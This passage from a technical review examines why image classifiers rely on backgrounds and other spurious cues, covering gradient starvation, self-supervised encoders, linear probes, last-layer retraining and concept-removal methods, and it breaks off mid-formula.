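Another possible explanation is that even an untrained network, with random weights, preserves some properties of the image better than others. Hermann and Lampinen studied the consequences in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), using stylised images with controlled colours, shapes and textures. As Shah and colleagues summarise the results, training can strengthen reliance on a useful feature that is already partly decodable from the untrained network, and can suppress features that are uninformative or correlated with others. If scenes are easier to decode than birds before training, the background starts with an advantage, but whether they are easier has to be checked for each dataset and network.

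*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) connects the head start to variance, meaning how much the pixels differ from image to image. It shows that the directions in which the pixels vary most are closely related to the directions to which a simple untrained network responds most strongly. One test used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which red or green usually indicates whether the digit is below 5. Colour accounted for 25.4% of the variance in the pixels, whether the digit was below 5 accounted for 16.6%, and the network learned the colour first. A background that fills most of a photograph could have the same advantage over a small bird.

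Even after more training, the network may not learn the bird as well as the background it learned first, and one reason is gradient starvation. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. This happens because the cross-entropy loss scales each image's gradient by 1 / (1 + e<sup>m</sup>), where m is the log-odds that the network gives to the correct label. Images that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore barely change the weights.

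The two-cue example shows the size of the effect on 100 images in which the bird is perfectly predictive. Before the network has learned anything, every m is 0 and each image contributes 0.5 to the signal for learning the bird, for a total of 50. Once the network has learned the background, with its weight of 2.94, the 95 matching images contribute 0.05 each and the 5 conflicting images contribute 0.95 each, for a total of 9.5. The signal has fallen by about four fifths, and half of what remains comes from the five conflicting images. Without conflicting images, the weight on the background could keep growing and the signal would shrink towards zero.

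Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, prove a general version under three assumptions. They treat the network as so wide that its output is a linear function of its weights, they consider only two classes, and they analyse two features at a time. A feature here is a direction in the space of the network's weights, and its strength s measures how strongly the training images vary along it. Let z<sub>2</sub>* be the network's response to the second feature at the end of training. If the first feature is the stronger and the two are slightly coupled, then

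dz<sub>2</sub>* / d(s<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>) < 0,

which means that making the strong feature stronger reduces the final response to the weak one. The theorem is about these mathematical directions. Linking it to photographs requires the further assumption that the background and the bird each lie mostly along one of them.

In an experiment with two-dimensional points, Pezeshki and colleagues moved the classes slightly apart so that a straight line could just separate them. The network then ignored the second dimension, which it had used before. Longer training and several standard remedies did not change this.

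Their results on Colored MNIST are harder to interpret. In their version, colour agrees with the label in about 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Standard training gave a test accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. But a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit agrees with the label only 75% of the time. The two-cue calculation gives colour a weight of 1.73 and the digit a weight of 1.10. Even an ideal classifier would therefore follow the colour when the two disagree, so the low test accuracy is not by itself evidence of starvation.

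They propose adding a penalty for large outputs, which stops the network from becoming very confident based on one feature. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, although they chose the penalty's settings with access to the test data. When they erased the digits and left only the colours, the penalised network and the ordinary one both scored 9.4%, because both still followed the colour. The penalty evidently helped the network learn the digit's shape without removing colour from what it had learned.

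Starvation can also be useful. If the strong feature remains reliable after training, not learning the weaker ones keeps the network from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

### Whether random batches help

Developers usually compute each weight update from a small random sample of the training set, called a mini-batch. This sampling adds noise to the training, which Li and colleagues argue favours core features.

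In one model, training is an evolutionary game whose players are the training images. An image following the core strategy mainly trains a part of the network that recognises the object, and an image following the shortcut strategy mainly trains a part that recognises the shortcut. An image's payoff is the drop in its own loss after an update. More images adopt the strategy with the higher payoff, and a few switch at random.

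Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how far each part has already been trained, every image ends up following the shortcut strategy in full-batch training and the core strategy in mini-batch training. Roughly, when core images are a minority in a full batch, the shortcut majority always dominates the update, whereas in a small batch core images are sometimes grouped together and receive the higher payoff. Li and colleagues also find that noise in the images strengthens the shortcut once it is large enough.

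The proof assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature. In support, Li and colleagues refitted the last layer of one small network and found that three of its 32 final neurons served to recognise digits and a different one to recognise colour. They also trained a network on Colored MNIST, once with full batches and once with batches of 128. The updates computed from individual images were grouped by colour after full-batch training and by digit after training with the smaller batches. But test accuracy was similar, 97.1% against 98.1%, and the test images kept the usual link between colour and digit, so the comparison gives little evidence about images that break that link.

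Other evidence suggests that the theorem's result does not hold generally. Shah and colleagues tried many batch sizes and other training settings on the data with the 95% feature, and the networks they selected still relied on that feature alone. Mini-batches are standard in training image classifiers, and many of these classifiers have large background gaps. Noise may weaken a shortcut, but it is not enough to prevent one.

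### Encoders trained without labels

Many encoders learn without labels, through self-supervised learning. A common method makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by randomly cropping and flipping it, and trains the encoder to give both copies similar representations. Contrastive methods also make the representations of different photographs less similar. The encoder therefore needs information that survives the alterations and distinguishes one photograph from another. The background often meets both requirements. Two crops of a photograph of a gull at sea will usually both contain water, but the only part of the gull in one crop may be a wing.

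Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, turned this into a calculation for the four groups of a dataset like Waterbirds. They use a number to describe how easily the alterations make two images look like copies of the same photograph. This number is r if the images share both bird type and background, b if they share only the background, c if they share only the bird type, and n if they share neither. They assume that the groups are equally large and that r is the largest of the four numbers and n the smallest.

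For one contrastive method, the best representation then has a direction for the background and a direction for the bird. Images lie at plus or minus a fixed distance from zero along each of them:

- background: √(r + b − c − n)
- bird: √(r + c − b − n)

If the alterations blur the difference between birds more than the difference between scenes, then b is larger than c and the background direction is longer. The representation still encodes the bird, but with a smaller spread.

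This matters when someone later trains a linear classifier on labelled images that all have matching backgrounds. The maximum-margin classifier weights each direction by its length. On a conflicting image, the bird then contributes r + c − b − n towards the correct label and the background contributes r + b − c − n against it. The difference is 2(c − b), which is negative, so the classifier gets every conflicting image wrong. If the training set included plenty of conflicting images, the classifier would have to use the bird direction, because only the bird would separate the labels.

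To estimate these quantities, Hamidieh and colleagues trained classifiers to tell pairs of groups apart and tested them on altered images. On Waterbirds, the error was 25.3% for groups that shared only the background, 11.2% for groups that shared only the bird type, and 7.8% for groups that shared neither. The order was the same on three other datasets. Some of the difference between the first two errors may arise because bird types are harder to tell apart than forests and lakes, even in unaltered photographs.

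The calculation already assumes groups of equal size, so it suggests that balancing the training images will not solve the problem. Hamidieh and colleagues tried three ways of balancing the unlabelled Waterbirds images. Worst-group accuracy, which was 48.3% without balancing, changed by between −0.3 and +3.0 points. But the encoder trained without balancing had an average accuracy of only about 51%, close to chance for two classes, so its representation contained almost no linearly usable information about bird type. This is perhaps because it was trained from random weights on fewer than 5,000 images. The result is therefore weak evidence about large self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2, which recognise objects well.

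An experiment on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong background cues, gives better evidence that such encoders keep information about the background. A linear classifier on a self-supervised encoder scored 79.5% on the original photographs and 53.5% when grey covered the box around the object, while guessing would give about 7%. Hamidieh and colleagues also propose a training method, LateTVG, which removes small weights from the encoder's later layers when it processes one of the two copies. This lowered the score on the covered images to between 42% and 51%, depending on the settings, but also lowered the score on the originals.

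### An objective that rewards separation

Maximal coding rate reduction is a training objective that directly specifies what a good representation should look like. It rewards an encoder for spreading out the representations of the whole dataset while keeping those of each class compact. Ideally, each class occupies its own set of directions, at right angles to those of the other classes. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a representation of the background alone can come close to this ideal.

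In their example there are two equally common classes, an object that always matches the label and a background that mismatches it with probability δ. One encoder reports only the object and another only the background, each using two directions at right angles. The object encoder reaches the highest possible score, J*. The background encoder scores

J* − ½ ln(1 + a² δ(1 − δ) / (1 + a)),

where a is a constant that depends on the chosen coding precision. A classifier fitted to the background encoder, when mismatches are rare, has an error rate equal to δ wherever it is used. The formula gives the same score for δ and 1 − δ. If the background matches in 99% of the training images and in 1% of the test images, the error rises from 1% to 99% while the score stays the same. A variant that requires one linear transformation of the representation to be optimal in several training environments does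 not rule out this failure.

The theorem requires mismatches to be very rare. With a = 2, the best possible score is 0.144. The background encoder scores 0.137 when δ is 1%, but only 0.113 when δ is 5%, as in Waterbirds, so at that rate the objective clearly favors the object. With no mismatches, the background and object encoders tie. Zhou and colleagues also show that whenever mismatches occur in training, every encoder that reaches the exact optimum in their example supports perfect classification. The failure therefore concerns nearly optimal encoders, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent finds them in practice.

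Their experiment on Waterbirds suggests that it might. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with the objective correctly classified 57.1% of landbirds over water but only 10.9% of waterbirds over land. The two-cue calculation predicts a difference in this direction when landbirds are more common, so class imbalance may explain some of the gap. Zhou and colleagues also mapped which pixels most affected the network for one training image of each class. The network was more sensitive to the background than to much of the bird, but two images are too few to show how it treats the rest.

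## Linear probes and refitted classifiers on frozen encoders

If background information helps during training, the trained encoder should retain it, and researchers can check this with linear probes. They usually train one probe to predict the background and another to predict the object. The two scores show whether the encoder has retained information about both.

### Two probes on one encoder

For a dataset like Waterbirds, the researcher randomly drops held-out images until all four groups are the size of the smallest. She then fits two logistic regressions to the frozen encoder's representations of these images, one to predict the scene and the other to predict the bird type. She tests both on new images and reports the accuracy for each group.

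A logistic regression turns the representation h into a probability. For the scene probe, this is

P(water) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w · h + b)</sup>),

and the fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise the cross-entropy loss. The balanced set is often small compared with the 2,048 entries of a ResNet-50's representation, so researchers usually add a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful entries to zero.

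Balanced groups matter because a scene probe could otherwise score 95% on Waterbirds by predicting the scene from the bird. The same method would score 50% on balanced test images. Control experiments address this reliance on the bird.

Izmailov and colleagues fitted scene probes and bird probes to encoders trained on Waterbirds. For a ResNet-50 trained without image augmentation (random changes to the training images), the scene probe reached 91.4% accuracy on its worst group. Bird probes on their ResNet-50s reached 91.1% in one set of experiments and 92.9% in another. Probes could therefore decode the scene and the bird about equally well, although the network's own last layer misclassified almost a third of its worst group.

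Training on Waterbirds did not consistently make the scene easier or harder to decode. Most of these encoders had been pretrained on ImageNet, and much of the scene information evidently came from there. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which gender is a spurious cue for blond hair. Gender became harder to decode from many of the encoders as they trained on it, so training can evidently weaken a spurious feature in the representation as well as preserve it.

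### Probing the object's own pixels

A single vector per image does not show whether the network encodes the scene separately from the object. Image networks compute a grid of vectors, each for a small region of the image. Ordinary classifiers average this grid into one vector, but segmentation networks, which label every pixel, keep it. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) uses segmentation networks to probe the object and its surroundings separately.

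The networks label each pixel "background", "landbird" or "waterbird". One training set has 615 images in each of the four Waterbirds groups. The other has 1,167 images in each of the two groups where bird and scene match and 62 in each of the two where they conflict, so 95% of its images match. The test set has 642 images per group. A second dataset, with the same two levels of matching, consists of unedited photographs of cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors. Its 95% level is close to the natural link in the source collection, where, among photographs with a clear setting, about 94% of cats were indoors and the same share of dogs were outdoors.

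For each image in a balanced set, Achara and colleagues averaged the encoder's vectors over the object's pixels and, separately, over the background's pixels. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the scene from the first few components.

As expected, the scene was easy to predict from the background pixels. After training with 95% matching, a few components of the object's own features also predicted it. The effect was stronger for birds than for cats and dogs. Because so few components were needed, the scene probably accounts for much of the variation among the object vectors.

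Some leakage is unavoidable because each vector in the grid also depends on pixels outside its own region, and vectors near the edge of a bird will include some of the scene. But the same leakage exists in networks trained on balanced groups, and Achara and colleagues found that the scene became easier to decode from the object's pixels as the training correlation increased. They report these probe results only for the ResNet-50 encoder.

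The networks' labels changed too. The table shows, in percent, how they labelled the object's pixels after training with the cross-entropy loss. MiT-B2 is a transformer encoder.

| Encoder and animals | Matching in training | Correct animal | Wrong animal | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 50 | 91.6 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 95 | 83.4 | 12.6 | 4.0 |
| MiT-B2, birds | 50 | 91.5 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
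| MiT-B2, birds | 95 | 87.1 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 50 | 80.6 | 8.4 | 11.0 |
| ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 95 | 77.4 | 11.6 | 10.9 |
| MiT-B2, cats and dogs | 50 | 90.1 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| MiT-B2, cats and dogs | 95 | 88.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 |

In the bird images, the networks still located most of the animal but mislabeled it more often. These figures are averages over all four groups, and the increase in errors is probably larger in the conflict groups alone.

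Achara and colleagues also tried three other training methods. One was group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced alongside Waterbirds to improve a network's performance on its worst group. Another altered the backgrounds during training. With 95% matching, every combination of encoder and method still gave 10.0% to 12.6% of the object's pixels the wrong bird label. For cats and dogs, the share of wrong labels rose in six of the eight combinations and fell in two, on a test set of only 500 images. This is weaker evidence than the paper's description of a consistent increase suggests.

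Two masking tests checked whether these errors occur only when the scene is visible. In one, a uniform average colour replaced the background. Networks trained with 95% matching still confused the animals somewhat more than networks trained on balanced groups, especially birds. Strong correlation between animal and background seems to affect how the network processes the bird itself, although the flat colour also differs from the training backgrounds and may contribute to the errors. In the other test, the same colour covered the animal, and the increase in wrong labels was larger.

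On Waterbirds, the networks could still locate the covered bird well. Achara and colleagues take this as evidence that the background alone is enough to locate it, but filling in the bird with flat colour also leaves a bird-shaped patch, which would be easy to find.

They also propose a warning score that needs no correct labels. It averages how undecided the network is between the two animals over the pixels it labels as an animal. Wrong labels were concentrated in the images with the highest scores. After training with 95% matching, they also appeared in images with lower scores, so a low score was weaker evidence that the labels were correct.

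### Refitting the last layer

The bird probe is a bird classifier, so it can replace the network's original last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed this as a remedy in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* and called it deep feature reweighting. They train a network in the standard way, discard its last layer, and fit a logistic regression to its representations of a held-out set with equal numbers of images from each group. To use more of the data, they repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

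Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the experiment. The table gives worst-group accuracy in all three studies (in %):

| Study | Dataset | First training | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Waterbirds | Standard | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | CelebA | Standard | 46.9 | 88.3 |
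| Izmailov and colleagues | Waterbirds | Standard | 68.8 | 91.1 |
| Izmailov and colleagues | Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| Le and colleagues | Waterbirds | Standard | 72.9 | 91.3 |

Refitting lowers accuracy on images whose backgrounds match the bird's class. In the study by Le and colleagues, accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 72.9% to 92.6%, but accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 99.6% to 95.6%. Kirichenko and colleagues report that average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. These drops would be expected if the new layer gives less weight to a cue that usually helps.

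Refitting doesn't change the encoder, so the representation must already have contained the information needed to recognise most of the conflicting birds. Much of the original failure therefore came from how the last layer weighted that information.

Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues supports this reading without any refitting. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different degrees of matching, then tested them on ordinary composites and on birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was as follows (in %):

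| Matching in training | Ordinary composites | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network trained on no conflicting images recognised birds well when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a composite image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This resembles the two-cue calculation, in which a heavily weighted background can outweigh correct evidence from the bird.

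Group DRO also seems to work mainly through the last layer. In the table, it beats standard training by almost 22 points before refitting, but the advantage disappears afterwards. Across six image and text datasets, Izmailov and colleagues found that no method designed to protect the worst group improved accuracy after refitting by more than one or two points over standard training.

Refitting also works on everyday photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to the original ImageNet-9 images. The resulting model scored 92% on objects against black backgrounds and 86% on Mixed-Rand, where the backgrounds come from random classes. Fitting the layer to Mixed-Rand images raised both scores significantly. Fitting it to a mixture of original and Mixed-Rand images also raised both scores significantly, with only a small loss on the originals.

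The benefit of refitting depends on how balanced the new layer's training images are. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of conflicting to matching images from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training and the refitting, while holding the amount of data constant. Refitting gave significant gains only when the images used for it were better balanced than the original training set. Worst-group accuracy after refitting was similar to that of a whole network trained at the same ratio. So the balance of the data used for the last layer seems to matter much more than training in two stages.

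### What refitting does not show about the encoder

Refitting leaves the background in the representation, and its success on Waterbirds does not show that the encoder learned its bird features there. Izmailov and colleagues refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 whose encoder was trained only on ImageNet, and it reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Training the encoder on Waterbirds as well raised this to 92.9%. ConvNeXt Large, a larger network, reached 94.0% without training the encoder on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. ConvNeXt Large's earlier training set included many of the same kinds of bird, so Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. A ResNet-50 that started from random weights was not competitive on Waterbirds even after refitting.

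Experiments without pretraining show more clearly when core features survive a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues used composites like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple handwritten digit above a harder image. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a probe could recover the harder image's class almost as well as a network trained only on the harder images. When the digit always matched, the original networks misclassified every conflicting image in their worst group. A probe could still recover the class with high accuracy if the lower image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck, so the networks' complete reliance on the digit was a poor guide to what their representations contained.

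Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, explain another way in which refitting can fail. In their model, the core feature predicts the label with noise of variance η<sub>core</sub><sup>2</sup>, and the spurious feature is a copy of the label with noise of variance η<sub>spu</sub><sup>2</sup>. The network is linear, and the solution that minimises its training error gives the core feature the share

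α = η<sub>spu</sub><sup>2</sup> / (η<sub>core</sub><sup>2</sup> + η<sub>spu</sub><sup>2</sup>)

of the total weight and the spurious feature the rest. Suppose the core noise has twice the variance of the spurious noise, so that α is one third, and the representation is a single number. To restore the core feature to full strength, the new last layer has to multiply that number by three. This also triples the background's contribution, which is now only noise. A representation with more entries gives the last layer more freedom, but Ye and colleagues prove that refitting can still fall well short of the best possible result when the core feature is the noisier one.

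Waterbirds is a favourable case because the bird type always determines the label, while the background is wrong 5% of the time. Ye and colleagues made it less favourable by flipping some of the labels. They compared worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer. With no labels flipped, an encoder trained on Waterbirds scored 1.8 points higher than the ImageNet encoder. Training already lowered accuracy with 6% of labels flipped, just above the background's error rate, and lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% flipped. When labels are this unreliable, it may be better to refit the last layer of the original encoder.

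A network can also lose useful information before its last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) refits a classifier on features selected from every layer and reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

High worst-group accuracy does not prove that the refitted model has stopped relying on the shortcut. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, tested this with composites of a digit and a photograph. They replaced the photograph with one from another composite and measured how much the output changed, then did the same with the digit. The core feature's share of the effect is

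E<sub>core</sub> / (E<sub>core</sub> + E<sub>spu</sub>),

averaged over the images, where the two E's are the sizes of these changes. It was 69.9% after standard training and 81.6% after refitting. In a network trained on digits that were unrelated to the label, it was 95.6%, so refitting removed less than half of the excess reliance on the digit.

Chew and Wang attribute most of the remainder to averaging the grid. At a single location, an entry often responded almost entirely to either the digit or the photograph, but averaging over locations mixed the two. They replaced the plain average with a learned weighting of locations, fitted together with the last layer on balanced images. The core share rose to 95.2%, although the layers that compute the grid had not changed. This separation is easier when the digit and the photograph occupy different halves of the image than when a scene surrounds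 a bird, and Achara and colleagues found the scene in the bird's own vectors.

Le and colleagues found signs of the same problem in photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their dataset had a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. Refitting raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. The latter became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 13 points. Heat maps of the refitted model still highlighted the patch in some images, and some entries of the representation responded to both patch and lesion. Le and colleagues acknowledge that heat maps are imprecise, so this is weaker evidence than changing the patch directly would provide.

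The method also needs images from the conflict groups, which someone has to identify. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared it with other corrections when such images were very scarce. They found that the shortage made the validation data unreliable for choosing a model or its settings, and that an automatic tool for finding the groups worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

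### Refitting large pretrained encoders

Some large encoders need a new last layer to do well on Waterbirds, even though they never trained on it. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* reports that a CLIP model's worst-group accuracy was 47.2% when it classified images by comparing them with text, and 88.9% with a last layer fitted by automatic feature reweighting. This method fits the layer without using group labels, by giving more weight to images for which an earlier classifier assigned a low probability to the correct label. Hill and colleagues argue that it works because many of these images come from the conflict groups. CLIP's representation therefore contained much more usable information about the birds than its comparison with text used.

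Other strong encoders seem not to need a correction. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped a Waterbirds test because DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer did not seem to pick up the spurious correlation. The paper does not explain why, but these encoders may represent birds so clearly that a classifier rarely needs the background, as in the two-cue calculation when the bird reading is 97% accurate. The background could still be easy to decode from them.

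### Camera and processing traces

Encoders also store properties of a photograph other than its background. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to predict how a photograph had been compressed, sharpened or resized, and which camera and settings had produced it. The probes did substantially better than chance on frozen encoders trained on ImageNet, although people can rarely see these differences. The traces are spread over the whole image, so cutting the object out of its background does not remove them.

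A researcher probing for compression or other processing can assign the processing to each photograph at random, which removes any link between the processing and the content. Background probes are harder to randomize, because moving a photographed duck from a lake to a forest requires visibly editing the picture.

Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the traces help networks predict labels because people tend to photograph different subjects differently. In a large collection of captioned images, for example, photographs of football were taken with longer lenses than photographs of plots of land. When a probe separates two kinds of natural scene, part of its score could therefore come from traces of the camera.

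To test the explanation, they linked JPEG compression to the class labels with a known strength. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings, then gave each training image its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. At p = 0, a probe on the trained ResNet-50 predicted the compression only slightly better than chance. As p increased, the probe became more accurate, and so did probes for resizing, camera make and aperture, which the researchers had not linked to the classes.

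Strong links also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary test images, but accuracy rose when the test images followed the same compression rule as the training images. One would expect this pattern from a shortcut.

The researchers also tested whether compression and other processing affected which images the encoder represented as similar. They classified each test photograph by its nearest neighbours in representation space. In one condition, they processed the photographs of the correct class in the same way as the test photograph and all the others differently; in the other, they did the reverse. An encoder unaffected by processing would give the same accuracy in both conditions, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the processing traces. This difference grew with p, which is evidence that the traces influenced classification and were not merely decodable.

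Probe scores did not always agree with results from image retrieval. Stojnić and colleagues trained further networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, with weak, natural or strong links between the subject and the camera settings. Stronger links made the camera interfere more with retrieving images of the same subject, but the probe scores showed no clear pattern, so a probe alone could have missed the change in the encoder's behaviour.

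Probes could already predict the compression accurately from the output of the second of ResNet-50's five blocks of layers. Their accuracy fell in the deeper blocks of the network trained on ordinary ImageNet images, but kept rising in the network trained with a strong link. The early layers of a network can therefore contain information about an irrelevant property that later layers largely discard.

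Changing the colours of training images, blurring them and converting them to greyscale greatly reduced the traces. For already trained encoders, Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer and trained it to make the compression hard for a probe to predict while keeping the representation close to the original. The layer also reduced sensitivity to resizing and to the camera used, and the encoders recognised objects as well as before or slightly better.

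## Control experiments on the probes themselves

A linear probe is a classifier, so it can use shortcuts too. Suppose an encoder reduces each Waterbirds image to a single number, 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, whatever the scene. A scene probe trained on images where 95% of the birds appear against their matching background will predict "water" when the number is positive and "land" when it is negative. It will score 95% on new images with the same proportions, although the representation contains nothing about the scene. On balanced images it will score 50%, because it misclassifies every image where the bird and background conflict.

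Balancing only the test images can cause the opposite error. Suppose another encoder records the bird perfectly and the scene with 90% accuracy. If bird and scene match in 95% of the images used to fit the probe, the bird predicts the scene better than the encoder's record of the scene does. By the two-cue calculation, the probe's prediction then always depends on the bird alone. It scores 50% on balanced images, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the scene is not decodable. A probe fitted to balanced images would score 90%.

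### Probes that detect an absent concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, produced the first of these errors in real encoders, though with text instead of images. They trained a classifier to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictions often contain words such as "never" and "nobody", so the researchers left out every example with a negation word. Recording negation would then not help the encoder with the task. Then they fitted a probe for negation.

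When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the probe's data, its accuracy was about 50%, correctly indicating that negation was not decodable. Accuracy rose as the correlation got stronger. On a representation that did contain the concept, a probe scored about 94.5% without any correlation and higher with it, so correlation can also inflate accuracy when the concept is present.

They also prove that a probe can use a correlated feature when it has no need to. The proof concerns a maximum-margin probe, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Such a probe uses the other feature if that feature also separates the labels among the examples closest to the boundary of a "clean" probe, one that uses only the concept. An invented example shows how this happens:

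| Image | Representation (bird, scene) | Bird + 2 × scene | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, water | (1, 1) | 3 | (0.4, −0.2) |
| Landbird, land | (−1, −1) | −3 | (−0.4, 0.2) |
| Landbird, water | (−1, 2) | 3 | (−1.6, 0.8) |
| Waterbird, land | (1, −2) | −3 | (1.6, −0.8) |

The sign of the second entry always identifies the scene, so a probe could classify the scene without using the bird. But the scene reading is weaker in the matching images. This could easily happen in practice, since the weakest reading among thousands of matching images will usually be weaker than the weakest among a few dozen mismatched ones. A probe that uses only the second entry has its boundary 1 unit from the nearest image. Giving the bird a weight of 1 and the scene a weight of 2 increases this distance to 3/√5, or about 1.34, so the maximum-margin probe uses both. It still classifies every image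 correctly, so you can't tell from its accuracy that it uses the bird.

### Removing a concept with a probe

The extra weight does more harm when a researcher uses the probe to remove the background from the representation. One common method, iterative null-space projection, fits a probe, deletes the probe's direction from every representation, and repeats this until no probe succeeds. The last column of the table shows the result of one round. Before this round, a bird classifier that uses only the first entry received 1 for both waterbirds. It now receives 0.4 for the waterbird over water and 1.6 for the one over land, so the removal has made its output depend on the background.

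A positive first entry still goes with water in the matching images, so if 95% of the images match, a second round would find a probe with 95% accuracy and delete its direction too, leaving (0, 0) for every image.

Kumar and colleagues observed both kinds of damage. They began with classifiers that did not use the concept, so removing the concept correctly should have left accuracy unchanged. On the contradiction task, accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and the label were correlated in the probe's data. On two collections of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

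Stopping early did not solve the problem. On artificial sentences whose length was the unwanted concept, one classifier ignored length at the start. After a few rounds of removal, its accuracy began to drop, and by then changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Some researchers take a drop in accuracy after this kind of removal as evidence that the model was using the concept, but these classifiers lost accuracy without having used it.

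Adversarial removal, which trains the representation to make a probe fail, had similar problems. It did not fully remove the concept, and it made some clean classifiers start using the concept. Stojnić and colleagues also trained a layer adversarially to hide JPEG compression, but assigning the compression at random should avoid the main cause of these failures.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, address the problem by fitting the scene probe and the bird probe together, with their weights at right angles. This makes the scene probe less likely to use a direction that the bird probe uses. The method repeats the fit to find further directions for each concept, uses statistical tests to decide when to stop, and removes only the scene directions. They report that it separates the two concepts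 better than earlier removal methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and the contradiction task. The method assumes that enough of each concept lies along directions at right angles to the other's, but they acknowledge that training may have mixed the two.

Least-squares concept erasure guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the concept afterwards. When the concept is correlated with other features, erasing it also removes information about them. For example, if the bird and scene match in 95% of images, a linear classifier that can identify the bird can also predict the scene, so the method has to remove information about the bird as well.

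For detecting a bad probe, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score. Applied to a scene probe, it is

ψ = |1 − A<sub>probe</sub> / A<sub>clean</sub>|,

where A<sub>probe</sub> is the probe's accuracy on the conflict groups and A<sub>clean</sub> is the accuracy there of a probe fitted to images of only one bird type. For the encoder that records only the bird, A<sub>probe</sub> is 0 and A<sub>clean</sub> is 50%, so the score is 1. For the probe in the table it is 0, because the probe makes no mistakes. The score therefore detects a probe whose use of the bird causes errors, but not every probe that would do damage in removal.

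### Object probes that respond to the background

Probes trained to detect objects can also rely on the background. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars, horses and buildings, to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. For each object, they then collected images without the object that the probe had wrongly flagged, and fitted a second probe with these as the positive examples. The second probes were trained without any images of the object, yet they detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first probes. Some of the flagged images may have contained similar objects, such as a cow instead of a horse, so the background may not fully explain the second probes' accuracy.

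A more direct test replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. Average accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. There was no control like Mixed-Same, so pasting itself may account for part of the drop. But visualisations also suggested that the probes used the background. Car probes responded to roads and vegetation, and building probes to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

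Probes trained to match the object's outline lost much less accuracy, dropping from 63.3% on ordinary images to 59.0% on random backgrounds, but they were worse than the ordinary probe on ordinary images. Averaging the encoder's grid over positions before fitting the ordinary probe helped slightly on both kinds of image. No method came close to recognising objects reliably on random backgrounds. A concept direction labelled "car" may therefore partly represent "road".

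### Decodability without learning

Even on balanced data, a probe may score highly only because the representation has so many entries that the probe can decode almost any property from it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) examines this possibility. An untrained network computes many random functions of an image, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate the property of interest, much as a sum of enough waves can approximate almost any smooth curve.

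They prove that, for suitable random features, the expected squared error of a well-chosen linear probe is at most

k K² R² / d,

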